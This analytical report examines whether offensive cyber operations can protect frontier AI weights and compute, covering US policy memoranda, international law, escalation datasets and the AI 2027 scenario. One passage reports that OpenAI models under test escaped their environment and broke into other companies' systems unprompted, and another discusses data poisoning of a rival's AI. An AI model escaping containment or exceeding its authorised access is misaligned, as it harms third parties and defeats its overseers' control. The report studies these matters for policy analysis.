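Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that NSPM-11 aims to harden AI systems against foreign theft and manipulation, which is a form of domestic defense.

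None of the 2018 provisions, the March strategy or the August memorandum specifically authorises offensive operations to protect AI developers. The military may not need specific authorisation. The 2018 law covers operations that respond to malicious cyber activity by a foreign power against the United States or "a United States person". Congress took the definition of that term from American surveillance law, where it includes companies incorporated in the United States. If Chinese intelligence officers hacked OpenAI, the law would let the defence secretary act against them, given the necessary approval.

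A separate policy statement in the same act offers less support for retaliating against a theft. It says that the United States should use offensive cyber capabilities, among other means, against foreign operations intended to cause casualties, seriously disrupt society, threaten the armed forces and the industries they rely on, or "imperil a vital interest". Copying a model does not obviously do any of the first three, so an official would have to argue that AI leadership is a vital interest, which the current administration plainly believes.

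A US cyber response would be easier to justify if a data centre were sabotaged. In 2022 Congress authorised the president to order Cyber Command to respond in foreign cyberspace to an ongoing campaign of attacks on critical infrastructure, and the White House now lists data centres alongside power grids and hospitals.

The March strategy is a statement of intent and creates no new legal powers. But its first part calls intellectual property theft one of the greatest threats to the world's economies, so an official could cite it to justify disrupting a Chinese group that steals models. The administration also promises to "frustrate the spread" of foreign AI platforms that censor and mislead their users. That aim does not depend on any theft.

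### Private firms against criminal groups

The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, which President Trump signed on 12 August 2026, brings private companies into offensive cyber operations. A company that passes vetting and signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security may collect information about threats from its commercial clients and propose an operation. An official from each department must review the proposal and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law.

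The targets must be foreign criminal groups. A group is excluded if it is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction", but officials are to assume it is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Many hackers work for a state on some days and for themselves on others, so their groups are not wholly under a government's direction. An American company could therefore wipe the servers of people whom a foreign security service regards as its own. In the terms of *Dangerous Thresholds*, this would be inadvertent escalation.

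A company that finds it has gone beyond its approved operation must stop and report it. The examples given are all of harm to Americans or to systems in the United States, but harm to a foreign ministry's server would presumably count too.

The memorandum does not mention AI, but it could apply to the theft of AI. The "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through stolen payment cards look very much like foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against an American company. Anthropic could pass what it knows about them to a participating firm, which could propose to shut them down. If a transfer station's largest customer was a Chinese AI laboratory, Beijing might well see the shutdown as an attack on its AI industry.

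Just Security notes that the memorandum does not rule out using AI agents to carry out these operations. It recommends first testing such agents on simulated networks, building in a way to shut them down, and restricting them to a narrower set of targets. These seem like sensible minimum conditions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped their test environment and broke into other companies' systems, although no one had told them to attack a real target.

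Companies may also be reluctant to join. Before the memorandum appeared, Ferren warned that firms that took part in operations against states could face retaliation and lawsuits abroad (*Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran*, Council on Foreign Relations). Limiting the programme to criminal targets reduces that danger but does not remove it.

### Critics and the theorists' replies

Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, describes the main worry as feedback. Disruption may wear adversaries down until they do less and the contest settles. It may also lead them to build larger forces and hit back harder, which would give the United States more reason to disrupt them again. Healey does not oppose every such operation. He wrote of the action against the Internet Research Agency that sometimes "you just have to stop adversaries from punching you" (quoted in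 Miller and Pollard).

Fischerkeller and Harknett answer that interaction is different from escalation. They expect more operations, by more states, against more systems, but they would call a move escalation only if it crossed the threshold of armed attack. This reply is coherent, but it settles part of the argument by definition. If rivals broke into American AI laboratories twice as often each year and never hurt anyone, the competition would count as stable under their theory, which would not reassure the laboratories or a government that expected to lose its lead.

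Miller and Pollard support persistent engagement but object to the idea of agreed competition, which they think isolates cyberspace from the rest of politics. (James Miller was the Pentagon's policy chief under President Obama.) Iran's cyberattacks on Saudi and Western targets in 2012 and 2013, for example, were partly responses to sanctions and to Stuxnet, the sabotage software that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. American officials who think only about cyberspace will overlook useful responses such as sanctions and indictments, and will be surprised when an adversary responds outside cyberspace. Miller and Pollard also dislike the word "agreed" because it seems to accept theft that the United States has always called unacceptable.

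The theorists concede part of this, saying that the competition is at an early stage in which states understand the outer limits but are still working out, by acting and reacting, which behaviour within them is tolerable. Max Smeets, another scholar of cyber conflict, accepts the term but thinks the area of real agreement is very small. On AI it may be smaller still. Washington and Beijing do not agree on whether distillation is wrong, and they have no past exchanges from which either could learn how the other would treat a sabotaged training run.

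Smeets has also warned that the doctrine will cause friction with allies. Hackers often work through machines in third countries, so disrupting them at the source can mean entering an ally's network. The head of France's cyber command has complained of "relatively aggressive" American operations against Russian intruders on European networks, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. Its researchers point out that cyberspace has no unclaimed territory to patrol. Fischerkeller and Harknett's proposed strategy includes coordination with allies, but coordination takes time, and the doctrine's purpose is to act early. Chinese developers rent computing abroad, so an operation against a Chinese AI project could easily begin in the network of a country friendly to the United States.

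Some dispute that restraint would be safer. Chatham House found no evidence that persistent engagement had caused significant instability. It also cites the argument that states get used to constant cyber incidents and so feel less pressure to respond strongly.

Critics of the 2026 strategy are more worried that it does not distinguish between spying and preparing for sabotage. Fattahi (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, compares two Chinese campaigns. Salt Typhoon spied on telephone companies, while Volt Typhoon gained access to water, energy and port systems that China could disrupt in a crisis. Fattahi argues that threats might persuade China not to use the second kind of access, but are unlikely to make a great power give up spying. The White House promises to punish both, and Fattahi expects expanded American operations to provoke responses that the country's weakened civilian cyber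 agency is poorly placed to handle.

The August memorandum blurs the same distinction. It defines a surveillance operation as one meant mainly to collect information, "including information that can be used for future Cyber Effects Operations", its term for disruptive or destructive operations. Under that definition, copying an AI developer's documents and mapping its cooling system for a later attack would both be surveillance operations.

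Specialists disagree about whether the White House strategy's emphasis on pre-emptive disruption is new. In *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), a collection of reactions from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Lewis calls it a major departure. Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber strategy, sees a continuation of the approach that began in 2018 and lasted through the Biden administration. Lonergan's view is more convincing, because defending forward has always meant acting before an attack arrives. She also notes that the White House has not decided what it is trying to do. The title of the strategy's first part, "Shape adversary behaviour", suggests that pressure will change a rival's choices, but much of the text beneath it is about defeating the rival's operations, which is closer to what Fischerkeller and Harknett recommend. A rival would want to know which aim the United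 States is pursuing when deciding whether an American intrusion is a warning or the start of a campaign.

### Other states

The United Kingdom has come closest to endorsing the American view. In 2021 the head of its Strategic Command described persistent engagement as legitimate and potentially stabilising, provided the government used it in moderation and kept reviewing whether it worked. However, Conrad Prince, a British contributor to the RUSI collection, thinks UK strategy has been weakest on actively countering threats.

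Several other American allies have given themselves the power to act in foreign networks but treat it as exceptional. Canadian law allows a foreign cyber operation only if other means could not reasonably achieve its objective. Czech military intelligence may intervene when a threat to important state interests is imminent and nothing else would avert it. The Netherlands regards offensive operations as the exception, and Belgium reserves them for national crises. Chatham House found that all nine NATO states it studied keep the decision to launch such operations at the highest levels. Under a rule of last resort, a government would often act too late to stop the theft of AI, because the file would be gone by the time it had tried everything else.

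## Can offensive operations protect model weights and compute?

Acting early helps only if there is a target abroad, which depends on how the thief gets in. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including hacking, bribery, rigged equipment and an armed break-in. An operation in a foreign network could do a lot to counter some of these and almost nothing about others.

### What an operation abroad could reach

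Offensive operations are most likely to work against remote intrusion, because the hackers have to use computers that someone else can break into. A state already inside their network can learn which developer they plan to steal from and warn it. Once the theft has begun, the state can disable the servers relaying the stolen weights. But its operators must already have access to those servers and know that a theft is happening. According to RAND, most advanced state-backed intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

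State hackers can also replace the tools and servers they lose. A government builds these for many operations, so each theft costs it much less than the full set did. Wiping one set of servers may interrupt several operations, but it is unlikely to leave a major intelligence service without another way to break in.

Offensive operations can do little about insiders. A foreign service may bribe or blackmail an engineer, or get its own candidate hired. Breaking into that service's files could reveal who the person is, which would be espionage and probably the most useful thing an offensive operation could do against this threat. Once an engineer leaves with a method in their head, there is no server to disable. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought such human routes were highly feasible even for amateurs, so offensive operations do least to stop the easiest way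 for algorithmic secrets to leak.

An attacker who tampers with a cable or cooling unit before installation may leave traces at the manufacturer, and spying there might expose the plan in time. Sabotaging the factory to stop one bad part would be drastic. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) instead recommends that governments find out which data centre components come from China and move those supply chains elsewhere. If rigged equipment is already sending data out, the owner can disconnect it without entering anyone else's network.

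Distillers get access to models as customers. A state could shut down the transfer stations that resell access to Claude, but Anthropic can already close their accounts, and when it closed one pool of accounts, Alibaba switched to another. The operation would at best pause the distillation, and the distiller would keep the answers already in its training data.

### Why nobody can be sure of getting a copy back

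Suppose A's operators find the stolen weights on a server in B and delete them. They don't know whether B's engineers copied the weights to a disconnected drive an hour after the theft, and B has no reason to tell them. Even if A searched B's networks for years without finding another copy, it could not be sure that none existed.

Corrupting the file instead of deleting it has the same weakness. B can calculate a checksum, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with another copy's. If they differ, B throws away the damaged version and learns that A is inside its network.

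According to RAND, leading models have already leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Those copies were public, whereas an intelligence service would keep a stolen copy secret, so the victim would know less about where to look.

Deletion is most useful in the short period before B has assembled and decrypted the whole file. After that, it might delay B if B was careless with its copies. B still needs chips to run the stolen model, and a large cluster is harder to hide than a drive. A could attack those chips, but B probably also uses them for its own models, so A would be sabotaging B's AI project rather than recovering its own property.

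Delaying a theft is easier than undoing one. A six-month delay gives the developer six more months of exclusive access to its model and time to improve its security. By then, though, the developer will probably have a better model, which the thief will want even more.

### Seizing QScan and QTRouter

On 26 August 2026, American officials seized the internet domains behind two Chinese hacking platforms. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) attributes both platforms to QTFY, a state-sponsored group employed by a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy and the Senate. The department named no AI developers among the victims, but a group that can get into those networks could plausibly try to get into an AI developer's.

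QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected them. QTRouter then passed the hackers' traffic through the infected devices, so that an attack seemed to come from another country or even the victim's own. According to *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026), the company sold stolen data and hacking services to China's Ministry of State Security and its armed forces. Both platforms used domain names written into their code to communicate and to check who was logging in, so they stopped working when the FBI took control of those names.

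The domain seizures were not an offensive cyber operation by the usual definition, because a court authorised them and taking over a domain name does not require breaking into a computer in China. The head of the Justice Department's national security division nevertheless called them "going on the offensive", and they had much the same effect on the hackers as disabling their servers. They were also public, which left Beijing in little doubt about who had acted and what they had done.

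On the same day, the FBI, the NSA and US Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF) published a 36-page technical advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Publishing a group's methods helps potential victims, including those the government doesn't know about, look for the group on their networks.

The gains were real but probably temporary. Lee (2026) reports in *Dark models* that QTFY had operated since May 2018, so the seizures came after eight years of hacking. They did nothing about the data the company had already sold. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, compares them with two earlier American actions against botnets, which are networks of devices that hackers control. One botnet had run for almost two years before officials disrupted it in December 2023, and the other had run for more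 than four years before they disrupted it in September 2024. A sister network of the first has more than doubled in size since then. Uren calls this a "discover, disrupt, rebuild, and hack cycle" but still thinks the disruptions are worthwhile.

Repeatedly disrupting attackers isn't enough to prevent the theft of weights, because a thief has to succeed only once and can do so between two disruptions.

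Offensive operations are better suited to protecting compute than weights. An attacker who wants to shut down a data centre in a crisis needs working access at that moment, and the owner can usually repair the damage afterwards, so even a brief interruption of that access may be valuable. The botnet that officials disrupted in 2023 had served the Chinese group Volt Typhoon. Losing its relays made it harder for the group to reach American infrastructure unseen, but owners still had to remove the group from the systems it had already entered. Disrupting botnets does not protect against missiles like those that hit Amazon's data centres.

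### A theft and a response in *AI 2027*

No government is publicly known to have answered a theft of frontier weights with a cyberattack. The most detailed account of how such a response might unfold is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. *AI 2027* warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and it sets the theft in February 2027.

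In the scenario, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to reach about 25 servers and steal around 4% of the model from each. An AI system that monitors traffic detects an odd transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours, and it is over before the government can stop it.

The fictional company has reached level 3 on RAND's scale, about where the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic now stand.

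In *AI 2027*, the US government first tightens OpenBrain's security. The company closes most of its external connections but keeps the links between the data centres that train its models, because slowing them would hold back its research. According to a footnote, it monitors these links more closely and adds a layer of encryption. This makes a second theft harder with only modest inconvenience.

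The president then authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has already gathered 40% of its AI computing in one zone and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Within about a month, DeepCent uses the stolen model to make its chips work almost as efficiently as American ones. The retaliation has neither recovered the weights nor stopped China from using them, and the two countries are closer to war.

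*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that American sabotage reduces the speed-up DeepCent's research gets from AI by 3% in April 2027, 10% in August and 40% in December. Chinese sabotage reduces OpenBrain's by 2%, 3% and 5% in the same months. Both sides start by planting hidden faults that can cause trouble for weeks or months, and later care less about being noticed. By August, American officials have asked for plans to bomb Chinese data centres, while hawks in Beijing want to act against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made.

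These figures are informed guesses. Dean drew on a poll that asked ten people at a security workshop how much better American AI would have to be at hacking for sabotage to add a month to the US lead within three months. Their combined answer was about 23 times better, measured by the length of the hacking tasks it could do. A worked example in the supplement also applies the 10% slowdown for August to the American company instead of the Chinese one. The December figure is therefore weak evidence for sabotage.

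The scenario's reasoning is more useful than its numbers. The fictional China isolates its computing before the theft because it fears American hackers, so the United States' reputation for offensive operations makes a later American attack harder. Even with the stolen model, DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has fewer chips, which suggests the theft was less decisive than the White House feared.

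The scenario could have ended with the attacks succeeding. Real Chinese developers also rent some of their computing abroad, where American hackers might reach it more easily.

### Is stealing weights unlawful?

A state that steals a company's files does not necessarily break international law, even though such theft is a crime in most countries. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a worked legal exercise from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, covers a military unit that hacks foreign technology companies for their trade secrets. It finds no general ban on economic cyber espionage. The spying state is responsible for a diplomat who took part from its embassy, and possibly for an insider at one of the companies, because they acted on the victim's territory. Under the exercise's reading of the law, the state is not responsible for the unit that hacked from home.

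The victim therefore has better legal grounds for complaint about an insider, against whom offensive operations are least useful, than about a remote hacker.

States disagree about whether a remote intrusion violates sovereignty. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes the main positions. France and the African Union, whose common position covers 55 states, regard any unauthorised access by a state as a violation. Most Western governments follow the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to how international law applies in cyberspace, and ask whether the intrusion caused physical damage, loss of function or interference with the work of government. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break, and the United States has avoided taking a position.

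Copying weights does not meet most of these tests because the original model keeps working. The owner loses only exclusive use of it, so Kurosaki somewhat overstates the loss in arguing that weights deserve more protection than ordinary secrets because "a state that loses the asset loses the capability". But the loss is not trivial, and Kurosaki fairly points out that the US government controlled the export of weights on national security grounds, although it later withdrew those controls.

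The test for force is stricter. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that whether an operation is an armed attack depends on its "scale and effects", not on the weapon or the motive. Australia, Estonia, France and the United States also judge cyber operations mainly by their consequences, according to the International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026). A theft that breaks nothing and injures nobody would not qualify as an armed attack, however valuable the stolen file.

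| Legal test | Copying weights remotely | Disabling a data centre by hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty, on the French and African Union view | Violation | Violation |
| Sovereignty, on the *Tallinn Manual* view | Normally no violation | Violation |
| Ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs | Normally no violation | Violation only if it coerces the government |
| Use of force | No | Possible if it causes serious physical damage |
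| Armed attack, which permits self-defence | No | Only if the damage is exceptionally grave |

A later use of the stolen model could cross these thresholds. If B used it to shut down A's hospitals, lawyers would judge that attack by its own effects, and A might have a right to defend itself. The theft would not give A that right in advance.

### What the victim may do in reply

A state may always respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that are lawful in themselves, such as sanctions or expelling diplomats. The United States has used sanctions and indictments against state-linked hackers since 2014, but as Kurosaki notes, these measures punish a theft after it happens and do not protect the asset.

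A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop a breach of international law and repair the harm. If copying the weights was lawful, the victim state can't use countermeasures and needs another justification for any reply that breaks international law. It could plead necessity, but that requires a grave and imminent danger, which stolen weights would rarely present.

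Even where there is a breach, the victim must show that a state was responsible. Many countries, including the Netherlands and Norway, ask whether the state had "effective control" over private hackers throughout the operation. Nanjing Xinjiuwei sold stolen data to government agencies. If a company like that stole a model on its own initiative and then found a buyer, its government might not be responsible for the theft. International courts tend to expect clear and convincing evidence, and a state that retaliates based on a mistaken finding is liable for its own unlawful act, as CCDCOE explains.

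Allies may not be able to help much either. Estonia believes states may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, France rejects the idea, and Canada sees too little state practice to support it.

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024) that a state could sabotage a rival's AI without any of these justifications. They consider data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. They say China's development of AI is very unlikely to be an armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. But they think carefully designed poisoning would probably not amount to force, and would be unlawful intervention only if it aimed to dictate China's choices or take away a protected power. They do not recommend such operations.

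The argument depends on sovereignty not being a separate rule. On the French view, which treats it as one, the intrusion needed to plant bad data would already be unlawful. The argument would also allow China to quietly poison American training data, just as it would allow the United States to poison Chinese data.

Washington faces the same difficulty with theft. It could adopt the French position and call every intrusion into OpenAI or Anthropic a violation, which would allow for countermeasures. But it would then have to justify each of its own intrusions into foreign networks, including those that defending forward requires. Kurosaki urges the United States to recognise that it can't call such intrusions violations without applying the same rule to its own, but does not urge it to adopt the French position.

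Even then, countermeasures must be proportionate and temporary, and they must end once the other state has met its obligations. Deleting the stolen copy would fit those limits fairly well, though A could never be sure the deletion had worked. Ruining B's next training run would be much harder to justify, because A could not give back the lost months if B returned the weights.

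## Have cyber operations led to escalation?

States have mostly reacted calmly to cyber operations so far, which is some evidence of how a rival might react to a sabotaged training run. No state is publicly known to have answered another state's cyberattack with military force, and in about two thirds of recorded cases the victim did not retaliate even in cyberspace. Scholars disagree about why, and about whether states would stay calm in a serious crisis or after an attack on something a government considered vital.

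### Counting operations between rivals

The best-known record of cyber operations between rival states is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and their colleagues compile from public sources. It grades the severity of each operation from 1, a probe of a network, to 10, an attack that causes mass death.

Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, analysed 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. Of these, 148 were espionage, 89 were disruptions, such as flooding a website with traffic until it fails, and 35 were "degradations", which damage the target's networks or what they control. None scored above 6. The two researchers then checked whether the victim replied with a cyber operation of its own within a year. Adding up the cells of their results gives this picture:

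| Severity of the operation | Operations | No cyber reply | Weaker reply | Equal reply | Stronger reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 59 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 101 | 79 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 52 | 30 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 272 | 184 | 19 | 39 | 30 |

Valeriano and Jensen say that replies to cyber operations rarely raise the severity. Only 30 of the 272 operations, or 11%, drew a stronger reply, so the claim is fair for operations overall. But about one reply in three was stronger than the operation before it, which is too many to call rare. Almost all of these stronger replies answered mild operations, which leave little room for a milder reply. Only one of the 67 operations at severity level 4 or above drew a stronger reply.

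Victims were also more likely to respond to damage than to spying, with cyber replies to 49% of degradations and 28% of espionage operations. Ruining a rival's training run would therefore seem more likely to bring a reply than copying its weights. But replies to espionage were often severe, and made up 21 of the 30 replies at level 4. Valeriano and Jensen trace 25 of the 35 replies at level 4 or above to American counter-operations against repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. American companies now also have the most valuable models to steal.

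The count leaves out replies outside cyberspace, such as sanctions and indictments, and replies that took longer than a year. It also ends before the United States had much experience with persistent engagement. Valeriano and Jensen thought the calm reflected a habit of restraint that the new American doctrine might break, and they did not see it as a reason to attack more. They also found that only 4% of operations had won even a temporary political concession.

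The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* announces a later version of the dataset, which runs to 2020 and contains 433 incidents. Level 4 incidents more than doubled, to 115, while the total grew by about 63%. This suggests that operations became harsher, though the team had rebuilt the dataset and added incidents it had previously missed. Few incidents still reached level 5 or 6, and none went higher. The announcement gives no new figure for how often victims retaliated.

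The newest count, *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath, 2026), examined 54 publicly documented campaigns from 2007 to 2025. It labelled 33 escalatory and 15 not, and excluded six as ineligible. It classified campaigns by their impact, whether a state or its proxy was behind them, whether they were linked to a crisis, and whether they went on for some time. Two people applied these criteria separately and agreed almost every time.

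However, the label describes the campaign, not the victim's response, so a long and damaging state campaign during a crisis could count as escalatory even if the victim did nothing. Arfaoui and colleagues explain that this is why they find more escalation than studies that look for military crises or armed conflict. The figure of 33 out of 54 is also not a rate for cyber operations in general, since the campaigns that attract public documentation are probably the more serious ones. The two sets of findings are compatible if states have been running harsher campaigns and their victims have mostly tolerated them.

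### Cyber attacks during a war

Cyber attacks might still make a war worse once it has started. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) tested this in *Invisible Digital Front* by checking whether a rise in cyber attacks was followed by a rise in physical violence, or the reverse. They studied Ukraine, where both sides had used hacking extensively since 2014, and Syria's civil war. Cyber attacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and hackers on both sides in Ukraine had trouble reacting to events on the battlefield.

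Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave it strong reason to use whatever cyber weapons it had. A Carnegie Endowment paper on the war concludes that disruptive and destructive cyber attacks may have helped Russia modestly in the first days and have done negligible damage to Ukrainian targets since.

These findings are better evidence of how useful cyber attacks are than of how dangerous they are. Armies already shelling each other have little reason to fight harder because a cyber attack wiped some hard drives. An operation against an AI developer in peacetime would attract more notice.

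### Why hacking may be a poor way to escalate

Erica Lonergan, who published earlier work as Erica Borghard, and Shawn Lonergan offer the most developed explanation for the lack of escalation. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), they argue that the features of cyber operations themselves make escalation unlikely.

One reason is that access takes time. A leader who wants to hit back during a crisis needs a working way into the right system that day, and the military may not have one. A missile can be aimed at a new target within hours, but hackers may need months to get into a new network, and the victim can fix the vulnerability they rely on at any time.

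The effects of cyber operations are also uncertain and usually limited. Planners cannot be sure that their code will work, and the victim can often repair the damage. A leader who wants to seriously harm a rival has more reliable means.

An attack also tends to reveal the flaw that let the attacker in. Once the victim repairs it, the attacker loses both its access and the intelligence that came with it. Governments value that intelligence highly, so they hesitate to give it up for a brief disruption.

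Secrecy can also limit escalation. If the public does not know about an attack, or the attacker can plausibly deny it, the victim's leaders can choose a mild reply, or none, without looking weak. The Lonergans think this gives leaders time to cool down.

The chapter *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023) examines the rivalries between the United States and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and finds little support for the idea that espionage campaigns cause escalation. The United States was more willing to use cyber operations against Iran and North Korea than against the two stronger powers, but the chapter judges that none of this activity was escalatory. In a separate article, *The Cyber Escalation Fallacy*, Erica Lonergan points out that North Korea has carried out major cyberattacks on South Korea at least four times without starting a war, although the two countries have many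 other reasons to fight.

Some of this applies well to frontier AI. A state with spies inside a rival's laboratory has a very good view of how close that laboratory is to a breakthrough, and could lose that view by sabotaging a training run. Secrecy could also help limit escalation, because a failed training run may look like an engineering mistake and the victim's government may prefer to accept that explanation.

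Other parts of the theory carry over less well. Pre-positioning does the slow work in advance, so a state that already has access to a data centre's cooling system need not spend months gaining it during a crisis. AI is also making break-ins easier, and Healey and his Columbia colleague Jack Snyder expect it to make networks more vulnerable and attacks more powerful. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) suggests that cyber weapons may therefore become destructive enough to make something like nuclear deterrence slightly more plausible than before. The theory depends on cyber operations being weak, so it becomes less convincing as they get stronger.

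The Lonergans make an exception for intrusions into systems that nuclear and conventional weapons depend on, especially nuclear command and communications. A state that intrudes on these systems could escalate inadvertently, with very grave results. If armed forces come to rely on frontier models for planning or intelligence, the data centres running those models could fall under the same exception. The Lonergans also warn governments not to treat the absence of escalation so far as permission for any operation.

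### Calm periods and crises

Healey and Robert Jervis, a political scientist known for his work on how states misread each other's defensive measures, accept that cyber operations have not led to war. But in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), they argue that this is not a fixed property of cyber operations, and that the same operation can ease tension between states in calm periods and add to it in a crisis.

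In calm periods, cyber operations may act as a "pressure release". A leader who feels obliged to respond to a provocation can order a cyber operation, which kills nobody, instead of an air strike. Valeriano and Jensen give the example of Turkey shooting down a Russian warplane, after which a wave of traffic knocked Turkish state banks and government websites offline. This was much less dangerous than a Russian missile strike on Turkish bases.

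Healey and Jervis describe three ways this could break down. Cyber competition could grow so intense that an operation sparks a crisis by itself. A crisis over something else, such as territory, could lead states to use their more dangerous cyber weapons. And in an acute crisis, a state that would otherwise have held back could attack because it believes that whoever strikes first has the advantage. They call this last reversal the escalation inversion.

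Healey and Jervis have reasonably good evidence that competition is intensifying, though the larger forces and bolder spying they describe fall short of war. The US Defense Department's central cyber force had no staff in 1988, 25 people in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. States also became bolder in using ordinary techniques. Chinese hackers broke into both main US presidential campaigns in 2008 and apparently only read what they found, whereas in 2016 Russian hackers published stolen emails to influence the election. Healey and Jervis concede that few incidents can be proved to be retaliation for earlier ones, but reply that officials keep citing their adversaries' behaviour as the reason for building larger forces and adopting more aggressive strategies.

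The case for the escalation inversion depends more on reasoning than on events. A cyber weapon may stop working if a victim repairs the flaw it relies on, so a state that expects a fight has a reason to use it early. James Miller, the former Pentagon policy chief, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to open a military conflict with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous". Healey and Jervis add that a country with fearsome offensive power and weak defences invites a surprise attack, because an enemy has both a reason to fear it and a chance of disarming it. This description fits the United States, which advertises its offensive cyber power while its leading AI developers cannot reliably keep out state hackers.

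Healey and Jervis call their conclusion preliminary. Their account and the Lonergans' predict much the same outcome in calm periods, so hundreds of incidents from those periods cannot show which is right. Individual cases from tense moments are more useful, but there are few of them.

### Four cases

Stuxnet is the nearest precedent for sabotaging a rival's AI project. The United States and Israel used it to damage the machines Iran used to enrich uranium, hoping to slow a strategic programme without bombing it. Iran did not respond with force. But Healey and Jervis say that Iran's hackers had until then concentrated almost entirely on dissidents, and that afterwards Iran raced to build and use offensive capabilities. It went on to flood American banks with traffic in a sustained campaign. Even if sanctions were part of the motive, as Miller and Pollard argued, the sabotage helped cause escalation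 as *Dangerous Thresholds* defines it, though the escalation was slow and stayed within cyberspace. A dataset that looks for replies within one year would also miss a reply that took a couple of years.

The best example of pressure release is the June 2019 operation against Iran, which President Trump used to avoid a war. In 2017, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, as recounted by Valeriano and Jensen, Trump had complained that "you and your cyber" were going to get him into one. After Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone in 2019, he ordered air strikes, then called them off at the last minute because they might kill about 150 people. He let a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems go ahead, and Iran did not respond with violence.

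It is hard to know how much the cyber operation contributed, because Iran might have held back just as much if Trump had done nothing. The relief was also brief. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops. Nothing suggests that the hacking caused these attacks, but it did not resolve the dispute either.

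In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed hackers working for Hamas. Healey and Jervis describe this as the main publicly known military response to cyber attacks, but note that Hamas is not a state and that the building was empty because of Israel's warning. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the raid added a target to an existing fight. The Lonergans write that no cyber attack has ever led a state to respond with military force, which is true only if this raid is excluded. Excluding it would be reasonable when asking whether hacking starts wars, but less reasonable for an AI developer whose staff were helping a government's hackers during a war.

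The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is the hardest case to fit into the argument. The Lonergans used this rivalry as one of four examples of contained cyber competition, and three years after their book the two countries were at war. Their claim can still hold, because they say only that cyber operations seldom cause escalation, and the two governments had plenty of other things to fight about. But the war shows that years of contained cyber exchanges do not guarantee peace. The strikes on Amazon's data centres also show that hacking did not replace heavier weapons. Healey and Jervis's argument suggests checking whether either side used its cyber weapons in the days before the fighting began for fear of losing them. The best evidence on that is probably still classified.

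### Why the record may mislead about frontier AI

Researchers can count only the cyber operations that become public. Riedel and Runge (2025) found, in a study of public datasets, that cyber operations against states are hard to detect and that conflict-monitoring systems often miss them. Healey and Jervis give an example. In 2018, according to press reports, Trump gave the CIA more freedom to attack Iranian infrastructure and to leak documents stolen from Iran and Russia. Any Iranian or Russian attack since then might have been a reprisal, and neither researchers nor most members of Congress would know whether it was.

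The missing cases include both unanswered attacks and secret replies, so they could make events look either more violent or calmer than they were. They matter less for the main finding, because a government can hide a hack far more easily than an air strike. A military response to a cyberattack would probably have become public, even if the reason for it had not.

The small number of grave operations is a bigger problem. None of the 272 operations that Valeriano and Jensen studied drew a military reply, but only 15 of them reached level 5 or 6. When something has never happened in a series of independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible chance at about three divided by the number of trials. That is roughly 1% for all 272 operations, but about 20% for the 15 grave ones. Real operations are not independent trials, so these figures are very rough. Still, the absence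 of military replies is weak reassurance to anyone planning an unusually damaging operation.

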